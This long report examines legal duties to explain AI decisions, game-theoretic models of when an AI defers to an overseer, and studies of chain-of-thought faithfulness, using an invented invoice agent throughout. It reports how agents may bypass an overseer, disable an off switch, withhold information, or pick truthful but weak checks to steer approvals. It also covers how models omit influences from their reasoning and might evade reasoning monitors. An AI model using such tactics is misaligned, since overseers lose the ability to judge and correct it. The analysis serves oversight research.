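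The GDPR does much less for overseers, because it gives them no right to the system's reasons. Article 22 covers decisions based *solely* on automated processing, so a company can often avoid it by having a person make the final decision. The Court made this harder in 2023, when it held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. European regulators' guidelines add that token human involvement does not count, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome. Article 86 of the AI Act is broader in one respect, because it also covers decisions that people make with an AI system's help.

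### Rules outside the EU

US lenders work under an older and more exact rule. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, entitles a rejected applicant to the principal reasons for the refusal. The official commentary requires these to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must give every principal reason, even one that has no clear connection to credit for the applicant, such as the age of a car. The rule therefore puts faithfulness above plausibility. If a similar rule covered the invoice agent, the agent could not cite the matching order and leave out the "urgent" email that prompted the payment.

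The commentary also offers methods for choosing the reasons. A lender can select the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who barely passed, or of all applicants. These methods work well for a scorecard, which assigns points to each factor, but it is much less clear how to apply them to a language model, which has no such list of factors. Applicants can sue for damages, but the rule gives no rights to the loan officer who oversees the scoring system.

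South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, covers explanation and oversight in a single article. Companies that offer "high-impact" AI, for uses such as hiring, loans and health care, must arrange for human supervision. They must also have a plan for explaining the system's results, the main criteria behind them and the data used in training. They have to explain only as much as is technically feasible, which could excuse the least transparent systems. The science ministry can order a company that falls short to correct the problem. Ignoring the order can bring a fine of up to 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, though the ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines.

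The US standards institute NIST has published the clearest set of criteria, though they bind nobody. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Phillips, Hahn and colleagues separate four demands:

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- Meaningful: the intended audience can understand them.
- Explanation accuracy: they correctly reflect why the system produced the output, or how it works.
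- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

A system can satisfy the first principle with a false reason, and the second with a false reason that is easy to read. Only the third requires faithfulness, which Phillips and colleagues distinguish from the accuracy of the decision, since a system can make a correct decision and explain it wrongly, as in Anthropic's arithmetic example. They note that researchers have established measures of accuracy for decisions but are still developing them for explanations.

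The fourth principle could help the bookkeeper most. Under it, the invoice agent would report that it can't confirm who owns the new account and leave the payment to a person. This requires the agent to detect that the owner is unconfirmed, which a skilled fraudster will try to prevent.

### What developers have committed to

OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023), by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes seven practices. One is legibility, which means that users can see what an agent is doing and why. The agent might show a ledger of its actions and its chain of thought, though Shavit and colleagues warn that the chain of thought may not reflect the model's real reasoning. They also discuss having a person approve important actions in advance, but note that users may approve without proper review if they lack time or context.

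Another practice is interruptibility, which means that the user should always be able to shut the agent down, and the shutdown should be graceful. For example, if the bookkeeper stops the invoice agent halfway through a batch of forty payments, somebody has to know which suppliers have been paid. Shavit and colleagues offer these practices as a starting point for discussion, with a long list of open questions. Their paper does not commit OpenAI to anything an outsider could enforce.

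Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, by contrast, addresses the models' own behaviour. The 37-page draft is meant to guide model development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It bars models from resisting shutdown and from hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). Models must also fail a task rather than work around the rules (*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, THE Journal, September 2026). For example, an invoice agent that followed the code would leave a $6,000 bill unpaid rather than split it in two to stay under a $5,000 limit.

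The rule on shutdown is useful even when explanations are poor, because a bookkeeper who doesn't believe the agent's reasons can still stop it. The ban on hiding reasoning requires less than a duty to explain would. If the word "urgent" influenced the agent but its text doesn't show this, the agent has arguably hidden nothing, but the bookkeeper is still misinformed. Enforcing the ban would also require evidence of the model's reasoning besides the model's own account.

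*Responsible AI*, Microsoft's separate guide for people who design its products, advises them to explain outputs and actions, prevent overreliance, and let users correct the system when it errs. The guide treats explaining and preventing overreliance as separate aims, which is wise because experiments have found that explanations sometimes increase overreliance.

### Duties without a test

The table compares who explains what under each text, and how close each comes to requiring a faithful explanation.

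| Text | Who explains to whom | When | Closest to a faithfulness requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Provider to deployer and overseer | Before and during use, from December 2027 | Instructions must be correct |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer to affected person | After the decision, on request | Explanation must be "clear and meaningful" |
| GDPR and C-203/22 | Company to affected person | On request | Procedure "actually applied" |
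| US Regulation B | Lender to applicant | After a refusal | Factors "actually considered or scored" |
| Korea's AI Basic Act | Company, under its own plan | As the plan provides | Main criteria, where technically feasible |
| NIST's principles | System to its intended audience | With the output | Explanation accuracy |
| OpenAI's practices | Agent to user | While it acts | Warning that chains of thought may mislead |
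| Microsoft's draft code | Model to the people in control | While it acts | Ban on hiding reasoning |

Several of these texts say that explanations must be faithful. Regulation B comes closest to setting a test for this, with its methods for picking reasons from a scorecard. For the systems that now cause most concern, the laws, NIST's principles and OpenAI's practices give no procedure for checking whether an explanation is faithful. They also set no minimum rate at which overseers must catch errors, and no maximum rate at which they may stop a system wrongly. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to declare how accurate the system's outputs are, but not how accurate its explanations are or how reliably overseers catch errors.

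A provider could therefore comply on paper even if its hiring tool's explanations made the overseer catch fewer errors, as explanation B did in the invented payments example. The provider could still point to an interpretation tool, a warning about automation bias and a working stop button.

Ben Green surveyed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restricted fully automated decisions, some insisted that officials keep their discretion, and others asked for oversight to be meaningful, for instance by requiring explanations. Green argues from research on human judgement that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask. He says the policies therefore do harm by making faulty algorithms look acceptable and letting agencies and vendors shift blame to the human overseer. He proposes that agencies show, before adopting an algorithm,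 that it is appropriate and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight. The public would then review the agency's case.

Gaube and colleagues share some of this worry. They warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it, and they think people usually don't specify what oversight should involve. They describe three measurable goals, in increasing order of difficulty: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and achieving better results together than either the person or the system would alone. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, similarly suggest that the technical standards under the Act should draw on current research into how people work with AI.

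Airports already test overseers this way. Software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screener spots them. A regulator could require a similar test for people who review the decisions of a hiring tool or a payment agent, with known errors planted among real cases, and set a minimum catch rate and a maximum false-stop rate. The test would need to be fairly large to measure the catch rate precisely. If reviewers catch 80 of 100 planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be from 71% to 87%, but if they catch 16 of 20, the range widens to 58% to 92%.

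However, planted errors test only for failures that somebody anticipated, and a language model may fail in other ways. In hiring, it is often impossible to establish who should have got the job, so a test could cover clear mistakes, such as a misread qualification, but not most questions of judgement. Green's objection also still partly applies, since reviewers might fail the test whatever explanation they receive. But a rule with a pass mark would at least reveal that before the system was in use, and the provider could then no longer cite human oversight as a safeguard. In the EU, the pass mark would naturally belong in the technical standards whose delay led lawmakers to postpone the duties.

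## What formal models say about explanation and the off switch

A pass mark for human overseers is useful only if the AI system leaves the decision to them. Since 2016, researchers have used game theory to work out when an AI system would have a reason to defer, meaning to wait for a human decision. The models are small enough to solve exactly and their players are ideal, so they show what an explanation changes when nobody is careless or badly trained. Real AI systems may not behave like these players.

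### The Off-Switch Game

A system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask whether this still holds for a robot that aims to serve a human but is unsure what the human wants.

The robot is considering a single action, whose value to the human is U. If the action would do harm, U is negative. The robot has three options:

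- act at once and bypass the human, which yields U
- switch itself off, which yields 0
- wait, which means telling the human what it proposes and letting the human either allow it or switch the robot off

The human knows U, while the robot has only a probability for each value U might take. A rational human allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative, so waiting yields whichever is larger, U or 0. That is never less than U and never less than 0, so its average can't be less than the average of either:

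E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

E stands for the average over the robot's beliefs. The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the robot's best choice without the human. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

Suppose the invoice agent is 98% sure that the roofing supplier's invoice is genuine. Paying a genuine invoice on time is worth $200 to the firm, and paying a fraudster costs it $4,800. Paying at once is worth 0.98 × 200 − 0.02 × 4,800 = $100 on average. If the agent waits and the bookkeeper knows whether the invoice is genuine, the average is 0.98 × 200 = $196. Waiting gains $96 even though the agent is nearly sure. The gain shrinks as the agent grows more confident, and disappears when the agent is certain.

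This result doesn't involve explanations, because the human already knows U and the robot only has to say what it proposes to do. The result also depends on the robot having no source of information about U other than the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs from those sources, and then decide for itself.

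In this game, acting without asking counts as disabling the off switch. In practice, an agent that pays a bill without asking usually leaves its stop button working. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) separates the two by adding an explicit shutdown command, which the AI can obey, block or trigger itself. A safe system should not block the command or trigger it itself.

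### Humans who make mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. They think a responsible designer would not give the passenger an off switch, because the car can determine what it should do and the toddler would press the switch for reasons unrelated to the car's driving.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, show that five numbers settle whether a robot should wait for a human who makes mistakes. They are the probability that the action is good, its average gain if good, its average loss if bad, and the human's chance of deciding correctly in each case. This is easy to restate with the symbols of the stop-rate formula, where p is the share of bad actions, h the catch rate and f the false-stop rate. If G is the average gain from a good action and L the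 average loss from a bad one, the robot does better by acting than by waiting when

(1 − p)·f·G > p·h·L

The left side is what the human's mistaken stops cost, and the right side is what the correct stops save. Suppose the bookkeeper catches half of the fraudulent invoices and wrongly stops 10% of the genuine ones. Mistaken stops then cost an average of $19.60 per invoice and correct stops save $48, so the agent should wait. If the bookkeeper instead caught only 20% of the fraudulent invoices and wrongly stopped 30% of the genuine ones, mistaken stops would cost $58.80 and correct stops would save $19.20, so an agent that cared only about the firm's money would pay without asking.

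Explanations can change h and f. If a good explanation raised the first bookkeeper's catch rate to 80% and lowered the false-stop rate to 5%, the advantage of waiting would grow from $28.40 to $67 per invoice. If an explanation instead made the bookkeeper more trusting, with a catch rate of 20% and a false-stop rate of 5%, the advantage would fall to $9.40. An agent that shares the firm's goal therefore has more reason to defer to an overseer if it has helped that overseer judge well.

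The robot also has to allow for being wrong about what the human wants. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) have the human first send the robot examples of preferences, such as which of two risotto recipes tastes better. The robot uses these to estimate how much the human would value a new recipe. They prove that if the human makes mistakes and the robot has no uncertainty about the human's preferences, waiting for the human to decide is never the robot's best choice. In 1,000 simulations with 30 error-prone preferences each, a robot that kept only its single best estimate never waited. They conclude that developers should build such systems only on models that measure their own uncertainty.

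However, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot becomes less useful when it is less sure than its evidence warrants, and that this loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

### When the AI knows things the human does not

An overseer who needs an explanation lacks some information that the AI has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) therefore models a human and an AI that want the same outcome but each see only part of the situation.

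In their File Deletion Game, a human wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability, and only the human knows which. The AI has obtained some code for the job. The code is equally likely to be legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0, and only the AI knows which. Running the code has these payoffs for both of them, and not running it yields 0:

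| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Modern code crashes the older system, which costs 5. Legacy code on the newer system merely fails to delete anything, which costs 1.

Suppose the AI always waits and tells the human nothing about the code. On version 1.0, running it is worth (3 − 5)/2 = −1 on average, so the human stops it. On version 2.0, it is worth (−1 + 5)/2 = 2, so the human allows it. The average payoff over the four equally likely cases is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The human stops the code in half the cases, including one where it would have worked.

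The AI can do better by sometimes not asking. It runs legacy code at once, for a payoff of +3 or −1, and waits for the human only when the code is modern. The human then stops the code on version 1.0, for a payoff of 0, and allows it on version 2.0, for +5. The average payoff is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4. Garber and colleagues show that no other strategy does as well unless the two can communicate. So the AI bypasses the human half the time, even though the human is perfectly rational and they share the same goal.

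Garber and colleagues do not work out what happens in this game if the AI reports the code type and then waits, but it can be calculated from their table. The human now knows both facts, so they allow the two cases with positive payoffs and stop the other two. The average payoff is (3 + 5)/4 = 2, the highest possible. The stop rate is still one half, as it was when the AI waited in silence, but the explanation changes which actions the human stops.

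| What the AI does | Average payoff | Stop rate | Catch rate | False-stop rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always waits, says nothing | 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Runs legacy code alone, waits with modern code | 1.75 | 25% | 50% | 0% |
| Reports the code type and waits | 2 | 50% | 100% | 0% |

Someone looking only at the stop rate would see no benefit from the explanation, and might even prefer the AI that bypasses the human, since it causes half as many stops as the others.

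### Full and partial reports

The File Deletion Game is a simple case of a general result, Corollary 5.6. If the AI has a distinct message for each thing it might observe, there is a best policy in which it always waits. After a full report, the human knows everything the AI knows, plus some private knowledge. The human can then make any good decision the AI could have made alone, so leaving every decision to the human makes the outcome no worse.

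The same reasoning shows that if the human can instead report everything to the AI, there is a best policy in which the AI never waits. In the File Deletion Game, the human could say which version the computer runs. The AI would then run the code in the two good cases and switch itself off in the two bad ones. The payoff would again be 2, and the human would never have to stop anything. While both sides share a goal, the model gives no reason to prefer an AI that explains itself over one that listens well. A preference for explanation has to rest on something else, such as doubt about whether the AI has the human's goal.

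Full reports are also rare in practice. A coding agent that has read a large codebase has seen far more than any readable summary could convey. Proposition 5.7 shows that a fuller but still incomplete summary doesn't always make the AI defer more. Giving the AI one more possible message never lowers the best achievable payoff, but it can make the AI defer less often.

The table below adapts the example that Garber and colleagues use to prove this. With their printed numbers, always waiting ties with the policy they call best, so the table breaks the tie by raising one payoff from 1 to 1.5. The AI sees the column (X, Y or Z), the human sees the row, and all twelve cases are equally likely.

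| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| Row 2 | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| Row 3 | −10 | −10 | 1.5 |
| Row 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the AI can't say anything, its best policy is always to wait. The human can't tell the columns apart, and only row 4 is worth allowing on average. The payoffs in that row add up to 30, or 2.5 per case.

If the AI can choose between two messages, it uses them to tell the human whether the column is X or Y, so the human can also allow the two cases worth 5. No message is left for Z, so the AI acts alone there. This loses 1 in each of rows 1 and 2, but the total rises to 39.5. If the AI always waited, two columns would have to share a message, and the best total would be 39. The AI therefore waits in only two thirds of cases, although it can now say more than before. With a third message, it can report every column and goes back to always waiting, for a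 total of 41.5.

This happens because the messages are most valuable in X and Y, where a mistake lowers the payoff by 10. A mistake in Z lowers it by only 1, so the AI acts alone there to keep the meaning of each message clear. Garber and colleagues also show that if X and Y become rarer and the stakes in them rise to match, the share of cases in which the AI waits can fall arbitrarily close to zero.

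Information from other sources can have the same effect. In a variant of the File Deletion Game with three operating system versions, the AI always waits if the human sees only the first digit of the version number. If the human sees the full number, the AI waits only half the time, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in the real world. Their examples show that additional explanation doesn't always make an AI more deferential, but not that it usually makes an AI less so.

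### What these results assume

Garber and colleagues assume that the human and the AI share a goal, that asking the human carries no penalty, that they interact only once, and that the human is rational. They expect these assumptions to fail sometimes in practice.

Their paper relaxes the last assumption by considering a human who ignores what the AI's choice to wait might imply. More information can make this human's decisions worse. In one example, one kind of action is always worth 1, another is always worth −4, and a third is worth either 2 or −3, depending on something only the AI can see. A human who can identify all three kinds stops every action of the third kind, since its average value is −0.5, and the average payoff is 1/3. A human who can recognise only the worst kind allows everything else, because the other two kinds together have a positive average value. The AI then switches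 itself off whenever it sees that an action of the third kind would be worth −3, and the average payoff rises to 1/2.

The less informed human does better here because the AI screens out the worst cases and the human does not interfere. An AI could therefore have a reason to withhold information even if it shares the human's goal, so good goals may not lead to full explanations. Real overseers also react to things that none of these models include, such as a machine's pleas not to be switched off.

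Asking also usually takes up the overseer's time. *The Oversight Game* (2025) treats human oversight as a limited resource and studies when to use it. In Tong's *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026), asking carries a penalty and each side knows things the other doesn't.

Tong's main example is a warehouse robot that proposes to grab an item from a high shelf at speed. The payoff is 430 on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if a bracket is about to give way. The robot's sensors reveal which is true, but the operator on the floor knows only that there is a 30% chance of a bad bracket. The operator therefore values the grab at 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49 and would allow it if the robot asked. A robot that knows the bracket is bad makes the grab without asking, because asking would lower the payoff by 100 without changing the operator's decision,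 and the shelf collapses.

Unlike many real systems, this robot can't cancel the grab by itself. But the robot and the operator both want to avoid the accident, so the failure doesn't come from a bad goal. It happens because the operator learns nothing about the bracket from a request for approval. If both understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the operator would stop the grab. Tong calculates that this understanding is worth 96 per proposal on average compared with never asking, even though the robot sees only an even chance that the operator has these preferences. A stated reason, such as "the bracket is broken", would presumably have the same effect if the operator believed it.

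Tong also drops the assumption that the robot and the operator interact only once. Over repeated rounds, the operator can learn from accidents or come to recognise the robot's requests as warnings. In Tong's model, the operator decides whether to step in before seeing whether the robot has asked, so a warning can affect this decision only from the next round onwards, which may be too late if the first accident is serious.

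### An AI that does not share the overseer's goal

The discussion so far has assumed a shared goal. Suppose instead that the invoice agent was rewarded in training for completed payments and now tries to get every payment approved, and that the bookkeeper knows this. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that such an agent can still influence a fully rational person without saying anything false.

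Their example is a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict. Both initially believe there is a 30% probability that the defendant is guilty, and the judge convicts if that probability reaches 50%. The prosecutor chooses what to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order, but must report the results honestly and in full. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

The same numbers can describe an overseer's decisions about an AI system's proposed actions. Each action is acceptable with probability 0.3, and the overseer allows it if they estimate that probability to be 0.5 or higher. With no further information, the overseer stops every action. With full disclosure, the overseer allows the 30 acceptable actions out of every 100 and stops the other 70.

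The agent does best with an in-between check, which all 30 acceptable actions pass along with 30 of the 70 unacceptable ones. An action that passes therefore has a probability of exactly 0.5 of being acceptable. The overseer allows all 60 actions that pass and stops the 40 that fail.

| What the overseer learns | Stop rate | Catch rate | False-stop rate | Correct decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
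| Nothing | 100% | 100% | 100% | 70 |
| Everything | 70% | 100% | 0% | 100 |
| The result of the agent's chosen check | 40% | 57% | 0% | 70 |

The overseer makes 70 correct decisions with the agent's report, the same number as with no information. Yet the agent gets twice as many actions approved as it would under full disclosure. The overseer's approvals are reasonable, since an action that has passed the check is as likely to be acceptable as not.

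For the invoice, the weak check might be to compare the order number, which a competent fraudster will have copied. A phone call to the supplier would reveal much more. An agent whose goal is for the payment to go through can compare the numbers, report truthfully that they match, and never suggest the call.

The agent can get fewer unacceptable actions approved when the overseer is more demanding. If the overseer allows an action only when the probability that it is acceptable is at least t, the agent can get at most 0.3/t of its actions approved, for any t above 0.3. At t = 0.9, the limit is a third of its actions, including only about 3 of the 70 unacceptable ones. An overseer who has a lot to lose from a bad action therefore forces the agent to reveal nearly everything. Kamenica and Gentzkow also find, in their general model, that the two sides can share less information when their preferences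 are closer. A partly aligned AI may therefore explain itself less fully than one whose aims are further from the overseer's.

Under full disclosure, a rational overseer stops every bad action and no others, so the stop rate equals the share of actions that are bad. That share is 70% here, 50% in the File Deletion Game and 30% in the warehouse. Without information, the stop rates are 100%, 50% and 0%. A complete and honest explanation can therefore lower the stop rate, leave it unchanged or raise it, depending on what the overseer would have done without it.

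Kamenica and Gentzkow's example assumes that the agent can't hide or distort the result of its check. They show that an agent without this constraint gains no more from a rational overseer, and may gain less, because the overseer has less reason to believe it. The overseer's protection comes from knowing how the agent chooses its evidence. An overseer who took any passed check as proof could allow all 100 actions, 70 of them wrongly, because the agent would look for checks that every action passes.

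The model is hard to apply exactly outside such examples. Tadepalli, in *bayesian persuasion*, considers it as a model of persuasive AI and expects that defining the set of possible states of the world will be practically impossible in most cases. Even without a list of those states, the bookkeeper can see the risk in letting the agent decide which check to run, and can insist on the phone call.

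## Tests of whether AI systems' explanations match what drives their behaviour

The formal models assume that the AI reports honestly, or that the overseer knows how the AI chooses its evidence. With a real system, neither is certain, so researchers test its explanations. They add something to the input that should make no difference, check whether the answer changes, and check whether the explanation mentions the addition. The bookkeeper could run the agent twice on the roofing invoice, once with the supplier's email as it arrived and once without the words "urgent, please pay today". If the agent proposes payment only when those words are present, but gives the matching order as its only reason, its explanation omits something that drove the decision.

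### One question, step by step

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) used a version of the test, shown here with an invented question. A researcher asks a model which planet has the shortest day: Earth (A), Jupiter (B), Saturn (C) or Neptune (D). The model correctly picks B. The researcher then chooses a wrong option at random, say C, and asks again, this time telling the model in an extra opening sentence that a Stanford astronomy professor favours C.

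This time the model picks C. The researcher counts the run as influenced because the answer changed to match the hint, and would have excluded it if the model had stayed with B or moved to D. A judge, usually another language model, then checks whether the chain of thought discloses the hint, as in "The professor says C and probably knows", or leaves it out, as in "Saturn is a gas giant, and its low density suggests that it spins fastest, so C". The disclosure rate is the share of influenced runs in which the hint is disclosed.

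Young calls this the faithfulness rate, which slightly overstates what it measures. The researcher checks only one influence, chosen in advance, so a model could mention that influence every time and still misdescribe the rest of its reasoning. A low rate is therefore better evidence of unfaithfulness than a high rate is of faithfulness.

### Disclosure rates from 2023 to 2026

The method goes back to Turpin and co-authors (2023). According to Young, they planted biases in prompts, for instance by arranging the answers to worked examples in a regular pattern or attributing an answer to an authority. These biases shifted the models' answers on a set of hard reasoning tasks, but the models' written reasoning did not mention them.

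In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and co-authors put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions, many on graduate-level science, and gave them to models trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised disclosure modestly at first and then stopped helping. When training taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

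Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. Five kinds add text to the prompt, and these changed the answer in 10,276 runs, about a third of those in which they appeared. Young then measured disclosure in two ways. For the stricter measure, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. For the looser one, Young counted any telltale word, such as "professor", as disclosure and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

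| Hint | Influenced runs | Disclosed, by the Claude judge | Disclosed, by word search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the answer key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

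The overall disclosure rate is 69.7% by the Claude judge and 82.6% by the other method. The gap is widest for the professor, probably because a model can mention the professor's opinion and then present the same answer as its own work. A word search counts that as disclosure, but a judge checking whether the answer depended on the opinion may not. A bare mention would still be useful to the bookkeeper, because an agent that writes "the email says urgent" has drawn attention to the word, even if it then claims the word made no difference.

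Claude, acting as judge, found that models disclosed social pressure, such as pressure from a professor, much less often than apparent rule-breaking, such as using a stolen answer key. An urgent request from a familiar supplier is closer to social pressure, so a model handling an invoice may often fail to disclose that such a request influenced it.

An overseer who sees only a model's final answer, as many do, may miss an influence that is plain in its reasoning. Young searched separately for keywords in the models' reasoning and in their final answers. In runs where the hint influenced the model, the reasoning referred to the hint about 87.5% of the time, but the final answer did so only about 28.6% of the time. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had one of the widest gaps, with 93% in its reasoning and 0% in its answers. Keyword counts are crude, but a gap this large is hard to dismiss.

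### Whether newer models are more faithful

The difference between Chen and co-authors' 25% and Young's 69.7% does not show that models have improved. DeepSeek-R1 was in both studies, and its rate was 39% in Chen and co-authors' study and 74.8% in Young's. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a broader definition of disclosure, and possible updates to the model.

Comparisons within a single study are safer than comparisons across studies. In Young's results, DeepSeek's newer V3.2-Speciale disclosed 89.9% of hints, 15 points more than R1. Qwen3.5-27B disclosed 68.3%, against 56.3% for QwQ-32B, an older model from the same family. Model size explained almost none of the variation in disclosure, and two models with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) were about 25 points apart.

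Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested 11 models, including some of the leading commercial ones of 2026. They gave the models hints pointing to a wrong answer and measured how much more often a model chose that answer without mentioning the hint than it did when there was no hint. With simple hints, the increase ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5, the newer and more capable of these two OpenAI models. GPT-5.5 did not follow hints especially often, but when it did, it was the least likely of the 11 to mention them.

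Anthropic's results are also mixed. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a report on the model's pre-release tests, finds that the model is less likely than earlier ones to claim falsely that it has finished a task. But it is also among the most capable models Anthropic has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Anthropic treats this ability and the model's skill at completing hidden side tasks as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor. Overall, the 2026 evidence shows better disclosure in some model families but no general improvement that an overseer could rely on.

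Planted hints are artificial, but researchers have also found unfaithful reasoning without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) asked models whether X was bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y was bigger than X. The models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a reasonable-sounding argument each time, so at least one argument must have been a rationalisation. The study also found models correcting their own errors without acknowledging them, and using plainly illogical shortcuts on hard mathematics problems.

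### Omissions and falsehoods

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that an explanation that leaves out a hint can be incomplete without being unfaithful, and that the hint test confuses the two, since any readable account has to leave out most of a model's computation. They found that in some models, more than half of the chains of thought that had failed the hint test passed at least one other measure of faithfulness.

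One test is to alter a model's written reasoning and check whether its final answer changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning* (2023) did this by cutting chains of thought short or inserting mistakes into them. If the answer stays the same, the model had probably already settled on it and wasn't using the text. The paper found that models relied heavily on the text for some tasks and not at all for others. This method tests whether the reasoning affects the answer, but reasoning that strongly affects the answer can still omit other things that influenced it.

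Zaman and Srivastava's distinction is fair, but it may not reassure an overseer much. The agent's statement that the invoice matches an open order is true, but the agent left out what the bookkeeper needed to know. Many researchers seem to expect more from chains of thought than they can provide. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) reports that about a quarter of the papers it surveyed treated chains of thought as a way of making models interpretable, as did 17 of the 27 papers on autonomous systems.

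### When the task needs written reasoning

The strongest argument that chains of thought are informative comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad, much as Korbak and colleagues do. A model that can use a hint without working through it has no need to write it down, so the hint's absence from the chain of thought is unsurprising. Harmful behaviour that requires planning, such as hidden sabotage, probably needs the scratchpad.

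To test this, METR gave three models mathematics problems they could not solve, along with clues to the answers. The answers were whole numbers, which made lucky guesses unlikely, and METR kept only problems the model had failed all ten times it tried. A correct answer therefore meant the model had used the clue. The 131 clues ranged from a plain statement of the answer to puzzles. In one of the harder puzzles, a software change log gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002.

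METR examined 21,272 runs in which the model could not have used the clue without writing something down. It found only three in which the chain of thought plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue, and it thinks it may have misclassified even those. This low number depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness. For example, if the clue is "7 + 8 × 2" and the model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, and then adds 7, METR counts the explanation as faithful because it shows the steps, even though the story about the dream is false. Under the stricter rule that the model must admit to using a clue, models were unreliable even with complex clues.

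An overseer may care less about either definition than about whether the text reveals the behaviour. METR had another model, OpenAI's o3, read the problem, the chain of thought and the answer, but not the clue, and guess whether the solver had used one. It identified 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those that didn't. It also identified about 99% when the clue was so simple that the solver didn't need to write about it, presumably because a correct answer without a real solution looks suspicious. So an explanation can fail the hint test and still be very useful to a sceptical reader.

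At these rates, most of the detector's flags would be false alarms if the misbehaviour were rare. If one run in a thousand used a clue, the detector would flag about 39 runs per thousand, and only one of those would have used a clue. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues reliably, and this prompt may have encouraged them to mention the clues as well. METR tried to account for this by having people write prompts intended to make the models disguise their reasoning, and it reports that the results held up against modest attempts to do so.

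Dhoot and Hao found a similar pattern in newer models. Their complex hints required a calculation. One, for example, told the model to number the letters from A = 0, add X and D, and take the remainder after dividing by 4. The sum is 23 + 3 = 26 and the remainder is 2, so the hint points to C. Models followed such hints without disclosing them at most 5 percentage points more often than they chose the same answer when given no hint. When they followed one, they usually wrote out the calculation. Dhoot and Hao point out that this doesn't show that the models were disposed to be open. Some may have been unable to work out the hint, or less inclined to use it.

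The protection also depends on what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Most of the models needed written reasoning to multiply multi-digit numbers, but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. As models improve, fewer tasks will force them to use the scratchpad. Even when the models could have worked out a hint silently, they usually wrote about it, and no model omitted it more than 30% of the time on any task. Dhoot and Hao don't know why, and warn that models could stop doing this if developers trained them against a monitor. OpenAI has disclosed that it accidentally graded the chains of thought of several models during training. It found no clear loss of monitorability, but would expect one if the training pressure were strong enough.

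None of this helps much with the invoice, because the word "urgent" can sway a model without any written reasoning. The METR result is more reassuring about elaborate misbehaviour than about small influences on routine decisions, which make up most of what the bookkeeper reviews.

### What models can report about their own internals

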